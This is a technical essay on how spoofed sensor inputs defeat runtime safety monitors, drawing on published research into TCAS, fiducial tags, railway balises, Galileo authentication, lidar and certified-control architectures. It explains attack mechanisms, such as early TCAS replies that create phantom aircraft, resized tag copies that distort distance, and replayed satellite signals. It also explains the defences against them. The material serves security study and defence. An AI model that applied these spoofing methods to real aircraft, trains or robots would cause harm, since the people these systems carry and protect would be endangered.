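Most airliners carry two or three radio altimeters so that the crew or a computer can compare them. Comparison works well when one unit breaks, but a base station beneath the approach path can disturb all of them at once, causing a common mode failure without an attacker.

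The main technical remedy is a filter that blocks frequencies outside the altimeter's band. The FAA says the rule requires altimeters to reject as much interference as current technology allows without harming their performance. A filter cannot remove the small part of a base station's signal that spills into the altimeter's band, so the FCC has cut the permitted spill, measured at the transmitter, to about a two-thousandth of the 2020 limit. Neither step would protect against deliberate transmissions in the altimeter's band, because the altimeter has to receive those frequencies to work.

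### Collision avoidance in the air

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a certified runtime monitor that regulators require on almost every commercial aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the crew when one could be 20 to 48 seconds from a collision, depending on altitude. At 15 to 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots must follow the command even if it contradicts air traffic control, and some modern airliners can carry it out automatically.

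TCAS sends a radio query to the other aircraft's transponder, which waits exactly 128 microseconds and replies with its height. The distance follows from the total time Δt:

d = c(Δt − 128 µs)/2

TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft itself but takes the height from the reply. The protocol does not authenticate the sender, so a false reply can contain any height. Distance is harder to falsify. A transmitter on the ground can make a nonexistent aircraft seem closer than the transmitter is only by replying before the standard 128-microsecond reply delay ends, which earlier researchers could not do.

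Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, spoofed a certified TCAS unit inside a shielded enclosure. Their system could reliably reply 28 microseconds early, so an attacker up to 4.2 km away could make a false aircraft appear at zero distance. Even an instant reply would extend this range only to 19.2 km. In 25 simulated approaches, the cockpit display typically showed the false aircraft within about 125 m of its intended distance. TCAS issued a first alert at about 1,500 m and a resolution advisory at about 800 m. When the false aircraft stayed very close, the advisory came within 20 seconds in all 200 trials.

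An airliner at 950 km/h covers 4.2 km in 16 seconds, and Longo and colleagues estimate the chance of an advisory in that time at about 80%. A transmitter on the ground would reach mainly low-flying aircraft, which are slower. At 460 km/h the same distance takes 33 seconds, longer than any trial needed, so the estimate seems low for aircraft near an airport. But the enclosure contained no other traffic on the frequency, and a real attacker would need a strong signal and good knowledge of the aircraft's position and motion.

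A second attack causes missed interventions. Ground stations can order TCAS to stop issuing resolution advisories, a feature meant for situations, such as parallel approaches, that would trigger needless advisories. The unit does not check who sent the order. In the laboratory, every false order took effect immediately. The display showed the changed mode, but the crew would have to notice it.

The manufacturers that responded saw no need to act on their own, because the weaknesses lie in the standard and affect every compliant device. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, covers all versions up to the current 7.1. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-11166*, the entry for the second attack, upgrading either to the successor system, ACAS X, or the transponder fully removes the weakness. False aircraft would remain a problem. Longo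 and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which 44% to 79% of attacks on ACAS X succeeded, with an average height change of 590 feet.

### The false alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport received TCAS commands to avoid aircraft that were not there. In a letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two committees, reported ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings. They cited an FAA briefing that traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system. According to the FAA, the Secret Service had run the system outside the agreed radio limits and without notice.

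At a Senate hearing, Ted Cruz said the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning (Fortune, 2025). The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this, according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service denied any such testing that day, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The statements do not necessarily conflict, because the agency could have switched the system on against a suspected drone instead of testing it, and Larsen and Thompson asked which it had done.

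These statements identify a source but do not explain how it made aircraft appear on cockpit displays. Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the advisories from radio recordings and the messages that aircraft broadcast during an advisory. Eight crews reported advisories over about three hours. The TCAS units gave the intruder's height as 2,300 feet in 106 of 110 messages, and its typical distance as 370 m. No pilot saw the intruder, and it did not appear on the controllers' radar. Random noise is unlikely to repeat the same height so often, so false transponder replies are the more likely mechanism. A stationary object could not explain the distances, because no single point lay within the reported range of all the aircraft.

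Longo and colleagues then reproduced such an attack in the laboratory and made a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than its transmitter. They used the broadcast messages to place the likely source about 900 m from the centre of a restricted zone where the Secret Service may legally use counter-drone systems. They give a source inside the zone a likelihood of 94.1% relative to their best estimate of the location, which is not a 94.1% probability. They call the events consistent with a deliberate cyberattack but leave open who was responsible. If the counter-drone system sent out false replies, the official account fits their data at least as well.

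It made no difference to the crews whether anyone meant to deceive them. They were on approach at about 1,200 feet when they received commands to descend, weeks after a mid-air collision at the same airport had killed 67 people. A crew that has received several false commands may hesitate to follow a genuine one, as with terrain warnings.

Longo and colleagues favour two defences that each aircraft could adopt without changing the shared protocol. The first compares the reported height with the vertical angle from which the reply arrives. To force a descent, an attacker would then have to transmit from above the aircraft, which rules out almost every attack from the ground. The second uses the frequency shift of the reply to check how fast the other aircraft is approaching. Their 2024 paper includes no experimental results for either defence.

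Locating the transmitter can also limit the damage. With the method in *Unknown Target*, messages from the first two affected aircraft would have narrowed the location of the source near Washington to an area of about 4.3 km² within 40 minutes, while the alerts went on for three hours. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, FAA officials said they lack tools to detect spoofing as it happens, partly because of limited funding, so they investigate only after someone reports an incident.

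## Fiducial markers: copied, moved and altered tags

Printed markers transmit nothing, so an attacker misleads a robot that relies on them by changing an object rather than a signal. Robots use these markers where satellite positioning is unavailable or too imprecise, such as in warehouses, at charging docks and on drone landing pads. Two widely used kinds are AprilTag, from the University of Michigan, and ArUco. Both look like coarse QR codes, with a black frame around a grid of black and white cells that encodes a number.

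### How a camera measures distance from a print

The software looks for dark four-sided shapes in the image, corrects their perspective, reads the cells and compares the result with a list of valid patterns. *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025) describes these steps for ArUco, and none of them needs a learned component. Li (2025) calls the detection of such tags "completely explainable" in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, which is why the tags suit a runtime monitor.

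The software calculates the distance from the tag's apparent size. A tag of width L at distance d appears w = fL/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The software gets f from calibration and L from its settings, so it can calculate d = fL/w. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tag 146 mm wide appears 29 pixels wide at 5 m. If the camera views the tag from the side, the far edge appears shorter than the near one, and the software calculates the angle from the difference. The four corners supply eight image coordinates, more than enough for the six unknowns (three for position and three for rotation). Olson's *AprilTag* therefore obtains the full position and orientation from a single image.

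### What the error-correcting code protects

Tag families have names such as 36h11. As iosoft's *Raspberry Pi position detection using fiducial tags* explains, the first number is the number of cells in the grid and the second is the Hamming distance, the smallest number of cells in which any two tags of the family differ at any rotation. If dirt changes five cells of a 36h11 tag, the damaged pattern differs from the right tag in five cells and from every other tag in at least six, so software can still identify it. Requiring tags to differ this much excludes most possible patterns. A grid of 16 cells allows 65,536 patterns, but the 16h5 family contains only 30 tags.

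Fiala reports in *ARTag, a Fiducial Marker System Using Digital Techniques* that such codes have very low, quantifiable error rates. Those rates cover errors from dirt, bad light and chance resemblance, but not deliberate copying. An exact copy has the same cells as the original, so the software decodes it as it would the original. Copying also requires no secret, because the lists of valid patterns are public, and the APRIL Robotics Laboratory at Michigan notes that an ordinary printer can produce the tags.

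The code also doesn't help much when something covers the frame, because the software then fails to find the square. *BlobBoards* (2026) tested this on synthetic images with an obstruction that always crossed the edge of the tag. With 10% of the area covered, the detection probability was 0.11 for AprilTag and 0.23 for ArUco. With 20% or more covered, the software found no AprilTags.

A hidden marker has the same effect as jamming, and the monitor needs a rule for it. It could let the robot keep navigating by its wheel sensors until the possible error in its position becomes too large. If that error grows by 2% of the distance travelled and the limit is 0.5 m, the robot can go 25 m past the last marker it detected before it has to stop.

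### Four assumptions

A monitor that uses a marker assumes that the marker has the identity its pattern encodes, matches the size in the settings, hangs where the map places it, and is the only one with its number. The effect of a false assumption depends on the monitor's task. A docking monitor needs only the distance to the marker, while a zone monitor uses the marker and a map to keep the robot out of forbidden areas.

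| False assumption | Example | Docking monitor | Zone monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Another tag's print covers the real one | Correct, unless the software looks up the size by number | Robot seems to be near the other tag's place |
| Size | Copy half as wide | Distance twice too long | Robot seems too far from the marker |
| Place | Marker moved along the wall | Correct | Position off by the same amount |
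| Uniqueness | Copy in another aisle | Correct for the copy, which may not be at the dock | Robot seems to be in the original's aisle |

Turning a marker slightly can matter more than moving it. If somebody turns a marker by 5 degrees, a zone monitor on a robot 10 m away calculates a position about 0.9 m to the side of the true one.

Robot makers state some of these assumptions in their instructions. Ubiquity Robotics' *Fiducial-Based Localization* tells users to give every marker its own number and to print the pattern at exactly 140 mm. According to Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Initialization*, the company's four-legged robot Spot needs a marker at the start of every automatic mission, and markers can also keep it from getting lost in areas with too few recognisable features. Spot therefore depends most on markers where it has the least other evidence of its position. In *Selective Placement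 of Visual Fiducials for Localization Tasks*, an Amazon paper by Carlson and Kolling, robots look at a tag before precise work to limit their position error. A false tag there could add to that error.

### A copy of the wrong size

Spot treats every tag as 146 mm wide, and Boston Dynamics warns that it will infer a wrong position from any other size. The error follows from the distance formula. A tag of real width L′ at distance d appears with width w = fL′/d. The software still uses the assumed width L, so it calculates

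d′ = fL/w = d × L/L′

A copy half as wide as the original appears twice as far away. Even without an attacker, a tag that an office printer has shrunk from 146 to 140 mm appears 4% too far away.

*Accurate Landing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Using Ground Pattern Recognition* (Wubben, Fabra and Tavares, 2019) describes a drone that detects a 56 cm ArUco marker from up to 30 m. A 28 cm copy looks the same from 15 m as the original does from 30 m, so the software would calculate a height of 30 m when the drone was at 15 m.

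Suppose a drone descends at 4 m/s and can slow down at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 m to stop. Its monitor has a perfect speed sensor and no delay, and it intervenes at a measured height of 4 m. Over the half-size copy of the tag, the true height is only 2 m, and the drone hits the ground at 2.8 m/s.

The result reverses if the monitor also derives the speed from the marker, by comparing successive distances. The half-size copy then doubles the speed reading as well, to 8 m/s, so the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 16 m and intervenes at a true height of 8 m, twice the necessary height. The dangerous copy is now one twice as wide as the original, which halves both readings. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of 1 m and intervenes at a true height of 2 m, and the drone again lands at 2.8 m/s. A separate height sensor would expose either copy, because for each 1 m the drone descended,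 the marker distance would shrink by 2 m with the half-size copy or by 0.5 m with the double-width copy.

Landing pads often carry tags of several sizes. The pad in *Precision Landing of a UAV on a Moving Platform for Outdoor Applications* (2022) has three groups of decreasing size, so that the camera can always see at least one group as the drone descends. If the software looks up each tag's size by its number, a tag with a false number also produces a false distance. A 10 cm print with the number of a 40 cm tag would appear to be four times its actual distance away.

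### Few experiments with copied tags

Published tests of copied or moved tags on real robots seem to be rare. Wubben and colleagues studied landing on genuine markers, and Li discusses faked tags without testing them. Li considers faked tags unlikely in a closed warehouse, where the operator controls every tag. That is reasonable for attacks by outsiders but doesn't account for attacks by employees.

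The nearest evidence from augmented reality concerns shared digital anchors, which fix a virtual object to a real place so that several users see it there. *That Doesn't Go There* (2023) reports attacks on Google and Meta systems that store such anchors. The attacks used known methods of image and GPS spoofing and were repeated in different places and under different lighting. The paper's example of possible harm is a construction worker who sees a virtual demolition marker in the wrong place. The systems used no printed tags, but they relied on the same assumption that a recognised scene is in its recorded place.

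An exact copy of a tag is itself a valid tag, so there is little need to test whether a camera accepts it. It would be more useful to measure how quickly a robot's navigation software, which also receives wheel and lidar data, detects that a marker contradicts those data.

### Railway balises

Security researchers have studied railway beacons in more detail. A Eurobalise is a radio beacon between the rails. A passing train's antenna powers it, and it answers with a short message, called a telegram, that contains its identity and can include its position, speed limits and gradients. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a runtime monitor that uses these telegrams. A driver or an automatic system controls the train's speed, and ETCS applies the brakes if the train could not otherwise stop in time.

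ETCS relies on the same assumptions as the marker about identity, place and uniqueness, but not size, because a train reads a balise only while passing over it. The balise's telegram has 75 check bits, which protect against accidental errors, as the code in a printed tag does. Lim, Temple and colleagues (2017) point out in *Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* that these bits are not a security check.

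Lim and colleagues simulated a driverless metro train that uses balises to stop within 0.3 m of its mark, so that its doors line up with the platform doors. When a falsified telegram from the first balise made the station seem much closer, the train stopped 43.9 m short. When the second balise sent a copy of the first one's telegram, the train stopped 21.8 m or 4.22 m short, depending on how the software handled two identical positions. Each of these errors would probably cause a delay rather than an accident.

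An authentication code, which only someone with a secret key can calculate, exposes the falsified telegram. But if the train only ignores that telegram, it overshoots by 1.3 m, and a copied telegram still passes the authentication check. The train therefore also compares each reported position with a stored track map and its own estimate from wheel or radar sensors. With both defences, it stopped within 0.23 m of the intended point under either attack.

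The comparison needs a tolerance because wheels slip. ETCS allows the train's own distance measurement to be off by 5 m plus 5% of the distance travelled, or about 160 m over 3 km. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerabilities, attacks, and countermeasures in Balise-based train control systems*, simulated genuine telegrams that reached the train from slightly wrong places. Each shift stayed within the tolerance, and the train then took the false position as its new starting point, so the errors added up. At 300 km/h the total error reached 1,323 m over about 28 km, enough to use up the whole margin that ETCS leaves for the driver and the brakes to react. The real braking models are proprietary, so Wu and colleagues built theirs from published standards.

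Lim and colleagues' second layer would probably miss this attack, because it accepts any authentic position within the tolerance and then resets its error estimate to zero. Keeping a running total would not help a train that only just meets the 5% requirement, since 5% of 28 km is 1,400 m. But Lim and colleagues report that real sensors can stay within 2%, or about 570 m over that distance, and a running total from such sensors would expose the error.

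In ETCS, telegrams can announce the next balise, and the train brakes if it doesn't find it. Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager (2026), in *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System*, note that this limits the harm from a hidden balise to a delay but has no effect on false balises. They identified 191 risks in the wider European system and rated 68 as very high with only basic protections, many of them because of balises. The number fell to 27 with all existing and proposed protections, and to 9 if trains also received their permissions to proceed only by radio and used balises mainly to find their position. These are analysts' ratings of effort and damage, not measured attack rates.

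They propose that a train should also brake for an unannounced balise. Some attacks that would have kept a train from braking would then make it brake instead, which is safer but still useful to an attacker who wants to cause disruption. In 2023, somebody halted trains in Poland by broadcasting a stop command over the radio.

### Signed, timed and changing tags

A digital signature in a marker's pattern could prevent others from inventing valid tags but not from copying existing ones, because a photograph copies the signature too. If the signature also covered the tag's size and position on the map, a half-size copy would carry a validly signed but false size.

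Signatures also take up space. A common type has 512 bits, which needs a grid of about 23 by 23 cells instead of 6 by 6. On a tag of the same width, each cell would be about a third as wide, so the camera would have to be about three times closer to read it.

Wu and colleagues propose a timed exchange for balises that can receive as well as send. The trackside equipment starts a clock when a train activates the genuine balise, and the train's authenticated reply must arrive within a short time. If a train travelling at 300 km/h replies only at a false balise 100 m further on, its reply arrives 1.2 seconds late. Lim and colleagues rule out such an exchange for fixed balises, which only transmit.

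Unlike a paper tag, a tag shown on a screen can change its pattern when challenged. In Li's proposal, a bus carries an electronic AprilTag on its roof, and cameras at a junction use it to calculate the bus's position. If the cameras see two tags with the same number, the bus switches to a new pattern and tells the cameras which pattern to look for. An attacker could watch the bus and copy the new pattern, so the bus and the cameras agree on an exact moment for the tag to switch and the cameras to take their picture. This leaves the attacker almost no time to copy it.

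Li has not tested this, though others have built changing markers for different purposes. The marker in *Dynamic Markers* (2017) changes size as a drone approaches, and the screens in *AprilTags 3D* (2020) show a robot's current state. A screen needs power and a secure radio link, and both become part of the trusted base. Changing the pattern also doesn't prove where the marker is, because somebody can move the screen to another wall.

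### Maps and inspections

A robot that can see several markers can compare the distances between them with its map. If two markers should be 4 m apart and the camera measures 5 m, something has moved, though the robot needs a third marker to tell which. This works like the consistency test in a satellite receiver and has the same limit, since moving markers together preserves the distances between them. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s can also reject a copied tag that places it 30 m from where it was ten seconds ago, because it can travel at most 15 m in that time. This second check doesn't work at the start of a mission, when there is no past position and Spot always needs a marker.

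Unlike a false radio signal, a false tag stays in place after the attacker leaves, so it can mislead every robot that passes, but it is also evidence of the attack. An inspector can measure a tag's size with a ruler and check its position against the map. A copy placed where no tag should be is harder to find, because the inspector has to search the whole building. Few people would notice a tag turned by 5 degrees.

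*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) proposes markers that are invisible to people and can't be cloned exactly, because each has a unique fine structure. A false marker could still mislead a robot that reads only the coarse pattern from a distance. A dedicated robot that regularly examined the markers up close would find the false one, but other robots could rely on it until the next inspection.

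## What authentication can prove about a measurement

A marker with a valid signature can still hang on the wrong wall, so a monitor's designer has to know what an authentication check covers. A check can support a claim about a signal's origin (a particular source produced it), its freshness (the source produced it just now) or its path (it came by the route the sensor assumes). Cryptography protects the path least, and any distance a sensor calculates from travel time depends on the path.

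| Mechanism | Origin | Freshness | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or secret-key code on a message | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with a time stamp and an independent clock | Yes | Within the clock's tolerance | No |
| Random change in a sensor's own signal | No | Yes | No |
| Secret elements in a satellite's ranging code | Yes | Only with an independent clock | Signal cannot arrive early |
| Timed reply calculated with a key | Yes | Yes | Source is no further away than the reply time allows |

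### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo protects its civil messages, which carry the satellites' orbit and clock data, with a scheme called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA).

A digital signature on every message would take up too much room. OSNMA has 600 bits in each 30-second block of a satellite's transmission, and a common type of signature has 512. Galileo therefore uses tags, which are short codes calculated from the message and a secret key. Tags have a drawback for a public broadcast, because anyone who holds the key to check a tag can also forge one. OSNMA avoids this by keeping each key secret until the tags that depend on it have arrived. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) describe the procedure:

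1. In one block, the satellite sends its navigation data.
2. In the next block, it sends a tag for those data. The receiver stores both but cannot check them yet.
3. In the third block, it releases the key.
4. The receiver checks the key. The keys form a chain in which each one yields its predecessor through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The receiver can therefore trace a new key back to a root key that carries an ordinary digital signature, but it cannot calculate the next key.
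5. The receiver calculates the tag from the stored data and the released key. If the result matches the stored tag, the data are authentic.

A receiver must check at least 40 tag bits for each set of data, so a random guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Only some of the satellites transmit tags at any time, but those tags also cover the other satellites' data.

### Why the receiver needs its own clock

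Once a key is public, a forger can use it to calculate a valid tag for false data. That tag would arrive about 30 seconds late, so the receiver needs an accurate clock to reject it. The guidelines therefore require a clock within 30 seconds of Galileo's. A receiver whose clock is off by up to 330 seconds may use special tags whose keys come five minutes later. If its clock is off by more than that, it must not use OSNMA.

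The receiver cannot take this time from the satellite signals, because a forger may be sending them. EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, suggests an independent clock or a secure network connection. A clock that gains or loses one part in 100,000 is off by 30 seconds after 35 days and 330 seconds after a little over a year, so even a cheap clock is good enough if somebody resets it regularly.

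According to *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024), self-driving cars will be able to check a time server continuously, while aircraft may rely on steady onboard clocks between maintenance sessions. The paper warns that an attacker can delay the messages to and from the server. A receiver can bound the resulting error by timing the whole exchange on its own clock. The server must have written its time stamp after the request left and before the reply arrived, so if the exchange took 0.2 seconds, the delay cannot have shifted the time by more than 0.2 seconds.

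### Operational status

OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports OSNMA, according to the Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

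The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) permits uses that affect the safety of human life only if certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement the service. The document does not guarantee that a position calculated from authenticated data is authentic, because that depends on the receiver, and the EU has no plans to certify receivers. EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* (2025) names civil aviation as a use to encourage, but under the present terms the safety case for an aircraft's terrain monitor could not rest on OSNMA alone.

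### Why a replayed signal passes

An authentication tag covers only the content of a message. In the pseudorange formula, the message supplies the satellite's position and the sending time, but the receiver measures the arrival time itself. An attacker who relays genuine signals a few microseconds late therefore changes the measured distances by about a kilometre while every tag remains valid. The clock rule doesn't detect the delay because its tolerance is 30 seconds.

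*Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) points out that OSNMA accepts matching data, tags and keys whenever the signal's time is within a set threshold of the receiver's clock. In its experiments, signals replayed within that threshold passed the OSNMA checks on a commercial receiver. Forged messages passed too if the attacker could shift the receiver's reference clock, because the receiver then treated a published key as if it were still secret. The independent clock is therefore part of what the system must trust.

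EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or jamming, but claims that it makes spoofing much harder because nobody can predict the tags and keys in the signal. That seems right for an attacker who would otherwise generate the whole signal in advance, as the Texas team could have done in 2013. OSNMA does less against an attacker who relays live signals. In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, engineers at the receiver manufacturer Hexagon, call the service necessary but not sufficient for security.

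### Authenticating the distance as well

To protect a signal's arrival time, the satellite has to put secret elements into the code that the receiver uses to measure that time. An attacker cannot send the code early because they do not know it yet. Two planned Galileo services will work this way. The Signal Authentication Service will use an encrypted signal from the current satellites, and another service will come with the second generation. In July 2026, the European GNSS Service Centre described the Signal Authentication Service as a future development. It also announced that Galileo will authenticate the navigation data of GPS satellites.

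The American counterpart is Chimera, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory designed for L1C, a newer civil GPS signal. Chimera replaces short stretches of the public code with secret ones and later reveals them. The receiver stores the signal it recorded and, after the reveal, checks whether the secret stretches were there. Chimera is at an earlier stage than OSNMA. It is one of the experiments planned for NTS-3, a test satellite launched in August 2025 that is not part of the GPS service.

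A scheme that reveals its secrets after the signal is sent can only authenticate the signal late. This hardly matters for navigation data, since a satellite's orbit changes predictably and the receiver can keep using data it authenticated a few minutes ago. But each arrival time is a new measurement. Chimera's design allows three minutes for authentication if a receiver has only the satellite signal, and a few seconds if it has a separate data link. In three minutes, a car at 60 km/h travels 3 km. A monitor that decides ten times a second would have to act on unchecked distances, and could stop trusting the signal only after it had acted.

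An attacker can also record the signal, including its secret stretches, and retransmit it a millisecond later with the code still correct. The receiver can detect the delay only with a clock far more accurate than OSNMA requires. To limit the error in each distance to 300 m, the clock would have to be accurate to within a microsecond.

### Challenge and response for active sensors

A lidar or radar can check that an echo is fresh by randomly varying the signal it sends, for example by fingerprinting its pulses or pausing transmission to listen.

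PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, detects spoofing by pausing the signal that a sensor emits. To escape detection, an attacker has to notice the pause and stop transmitting too, and the defence assumes that every real circuit needs some time to do this.

In 2016, Shin and colleagues showed that a digital sensor may miss this delay because it reads its input only at intervals. Suppose it takes a reading every 100 microseconds and the attacker needs 10 microseconds to notice the silence and stop. If the silence begins just after a reading, the attacker has been quiet for 90 microseconds by the next one. Shin and colleagues used cheap electronics to bypass the check this way on a medical drop counter, which measures an infusion by counting the drops.

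A sensor that took a reading every microsecond would detect the attacker's signal about ten times before the signal stopped. But the designer would have to know the fastest attacker's reaction time, which falls as electronics improve. Faster sampling is still worthwhile because it excludes slow attackers, though it gives no bound that a safety proof could use.

Even a perfect challenge-response test shows only that the signal is a response to the challenge, so mirrors and reflecting tags still pass.

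### Distance bounding

A device with a secret key can do more than reflect a signal, and the timing of its answer limits how far away it can be. In distance bounding, which Brands and Chaum proposed in 1993, the verifier sends a random bit, and the other device immediately returns a bit that it calculates from the challenge and a secret. If the exchange takes Δt, and the device needs at least time p to answer, its distance d cannot exceed

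d ≤ c(Δt − p)/2

An attacker who answers for the device has to guess each secret bit. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 exchanges is about one in a million. A relay can pass on the correct bits, but it can't make them travel faster than light.

Timing the signal's round trip can prevent thieves from unlocking a car by relaying the signal from a key in the house. If the key is 15 m away, the signal needs at least 100 billionths of a second (100 ns) to travel there and back, however good the relay is. If the key is 2 m away, the signal needs about 13 ns. A car that unlocks only when the key is within 2 m would reject the relayed key, provided that it can time the exchange accurately enough.

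The answering time p must be very short, because if the device normally takes a microsecond to answer and an attacker can answer instantly, the attacker can appear 150 m nearer than they are. Longo and colleagues exploited this in TCAS, whose standard reply delay is 128 microseconds.

Distance bounding rules out measured distances that are shorter than the true distance, which is the dangerous error for a car key. A braking monitor, however, can miss an obstacle when the measured distance is too long. Suppose every car carried a device that answered distance-bounding challenges. An attacker who blocked the answer from the car in front and sent it on 100 ns late would make that car appear 15 m further away. The bound would still hold, because the car is no further away than the measured distance. The method also could not measure the distance to pedestrians or fallen branches, which would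 not answer the challenges.

Fixed stations can use the same limit to protect against a false position. If a car is 400 m along a straight road with stations at 0 m and 1,000 m, timed exchanges with them give distances of 400 m and 600 m. To make the car calculate a position of 500 m, an attacker would have to shorten the second distance by 100 m, which is impossible. On a plane, three stations protect the triangle between them in the same way, because any false position inside it is nearer to at least one station than the car's true position is. The protection does not extend outside the triangle or, on the road, beyond either station. A car at 1,200 m measures distances of 1,200 m and 200 m, and if the attacker adds 100 m to both, the car calculates a position of 1,300 m without any contradiction.

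Satellite navigation cannot use this method in its present form, because the signals travel only one way and the receiver cannot send a challenge.

### Certified Control

Cryptography can also protect a measurement after the sensor has made it. Chow and colleagues propose an architecture called Certified Control as an alternative to a monitor with its own perception. The complex controller looks for evidence that its next action is safe and sends that evidence to the monitor in a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, selected signed sensor readings and sometimes an interpretation, such as the position of the lane lines. Checking the evidence is much simpler than finding it, which may take a neural network.

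Their main example is a lidar certificate for driving straight ahead. Each lidar point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the line between the lidar and that point. If enough distant points cover the lane, they rule out any obstacle above a certain size. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the checks that the monitor makes:

- Authenticity: the lidar signed every point.
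- Distance: only points beyond the car's stopping distance count.
- Spread: the points extend across the width of the lane and the height of a vehicle.
- Density: every row of the scan that falls within the lane contributes points, and no horizontal gap between them exceeds a set limit.

With one choice of limit, the certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m and at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. The car at 60 km/h needs 28.2 m to stop, and at that distance the certificate rules out obstacles at least about 26 cm wide. That is enough to detect a pedestrian, but at 96 m the certificate could miss a motorcycle. A stricter limit requires more points.

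The experiments used a one-tenth-scale model car. When the team dropped paper confetti in front of it as snow, the controller left out the points on the confetti, and the monitor accepted the rest as evidence of a clear lane. The team then misconfigured the controller's filter so that it also removed the points on some plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. This left too wide a gap, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The snow filter can therefore make mistakes without endangering the car, which resolves part of the dilemma that Chow and colleagues describe for ordinary monitors.

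The monitor took 82 lines of code and the controller 2,231, about 27 times as many. More than nine-tenths of the controller's lines come from existing software libraries, and the team wrote only 167. A real car's controller would be far larger, so the comparison probably understates the gap. The figure for the monitor may also be too low, because Richmond tested the signatures in a separate simulation, not on the model car, and the 82 lines probably don't include the code to check them. The team has not formally verified the monitor, though its small size makes that realistic.

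The signatures have to keep up with the lidar, which delivered a scan every 50 milliseconds. The controller reduced each scan from more than 25,000 points to about 70. Signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a hash function and a shared secret, and 18 milliseconds with Ed25519, a public-key method designed for speed. Two older public-key methods were too slow, taking 506 and 806 milliseconds.

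### Can the evidence be faked?

Chow and colleagues write that the signed readings "cannot be faked", so no attacker could pass off a dangerous situation as a safe one. The argument is good against a malicious controller. If there is a mailbox 10 m ahead, the controller can include the points on it, which are too close to count. It can also leave them out, which creates a gap, or invent points, which lack a valid signature. It could present old readings from an empty road, but Richmond has the lidar sign a time stamp with each point, and the monitor rejects stale ones. This assumes that the lidar and monitor have synchronised clocks.

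An attacker at the roadside can deceive the car without breaking any of these checks. Suppose an obstacle is 20 m away and the attacker uses false light to move its points to 45 m. The lidar measures 45 m and signs that value. The controller includes the points, they pass the monitor's checks for authenticity, distance, spread and density, and the car drives on. The signature protects the false distance, since nobody could correct it without making the signature invalid. Richmond's thesis states this limit by excluding physical attacks on the sensor's readings, such as reflective surfaces on the road, from its threat model. Chow and colleagues' wording leaves the limit out.

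Flooding would probably fail to produce a valid certificate. If the false distances again spread evenly between 0 and 150 m, about 19% of the points are too close to count. At the scan density of the model car's lidar, one missing point leaves a gap within the limit described above, but two adjacent missing points leave a gap that exceeds it. The lane at 28.2 m takes up about 33 points in each row, so the chance of at least one such gap is about 64% in one row and 95% if three rows cross the lane. The monitor would usually reject the certificate, which would force an intervention. Nobody has tested this, and an attacker who can choose the distances could avoid leaving these gaps.

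The signatures still stop an attacker who has taken over the driving software through its internet connection from changing what the lidar measured. To falsify a measurement, that attacker would have to bring a light source or a mirror to the road.

### An authentic channel with a false value

A reading can mislead a monitor even if no outsider has tampered with the signal. Chow and colleagues built a second certificate for lane lines, in which the controller submits a signed camera image and the lines it reports finding there. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that the image shows markings where they should be. They tested it on footage of a Tesla that had almost driven into a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a strip of reflected sunlight along the barrier for a lane line. The monitor rejected the lines because their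 geometry was wrong. But the researchers accept that another strip of light could pass both tests, and a signature would not help, because the camera did record the light.

The researchers added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lane lines lie on the ground. They tested this with one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform. Both looked like plausible lane lines to the camera, but the combined certificate revealed that one was raised. The second physical measurement made this possible, but it also added the software that works out where the ground is to the trusted base, and they consider that software too complex to verify easily.

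Al-Eryani finds the same gap in the security standards for O-RAN, the open design for mobile networks in which the preprint's learned controller runs. The standards cover 13 areas, including certificates, access rights and the protection of machine-learning models. According to Al-Eryani, all of these controls check whether a component is authentic, authorised, confidential or intact, and none checks whether an action suits the network's actual state. A compromised application with valid credentials could keep sending harmful commands indefinitely. The preprint's explanation is that "control loops consume content rather than channels". Similarly, a distance reading sent to a braking monitor can carry a valid signature and still be wrong.

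## How many measurement channels must stay honest

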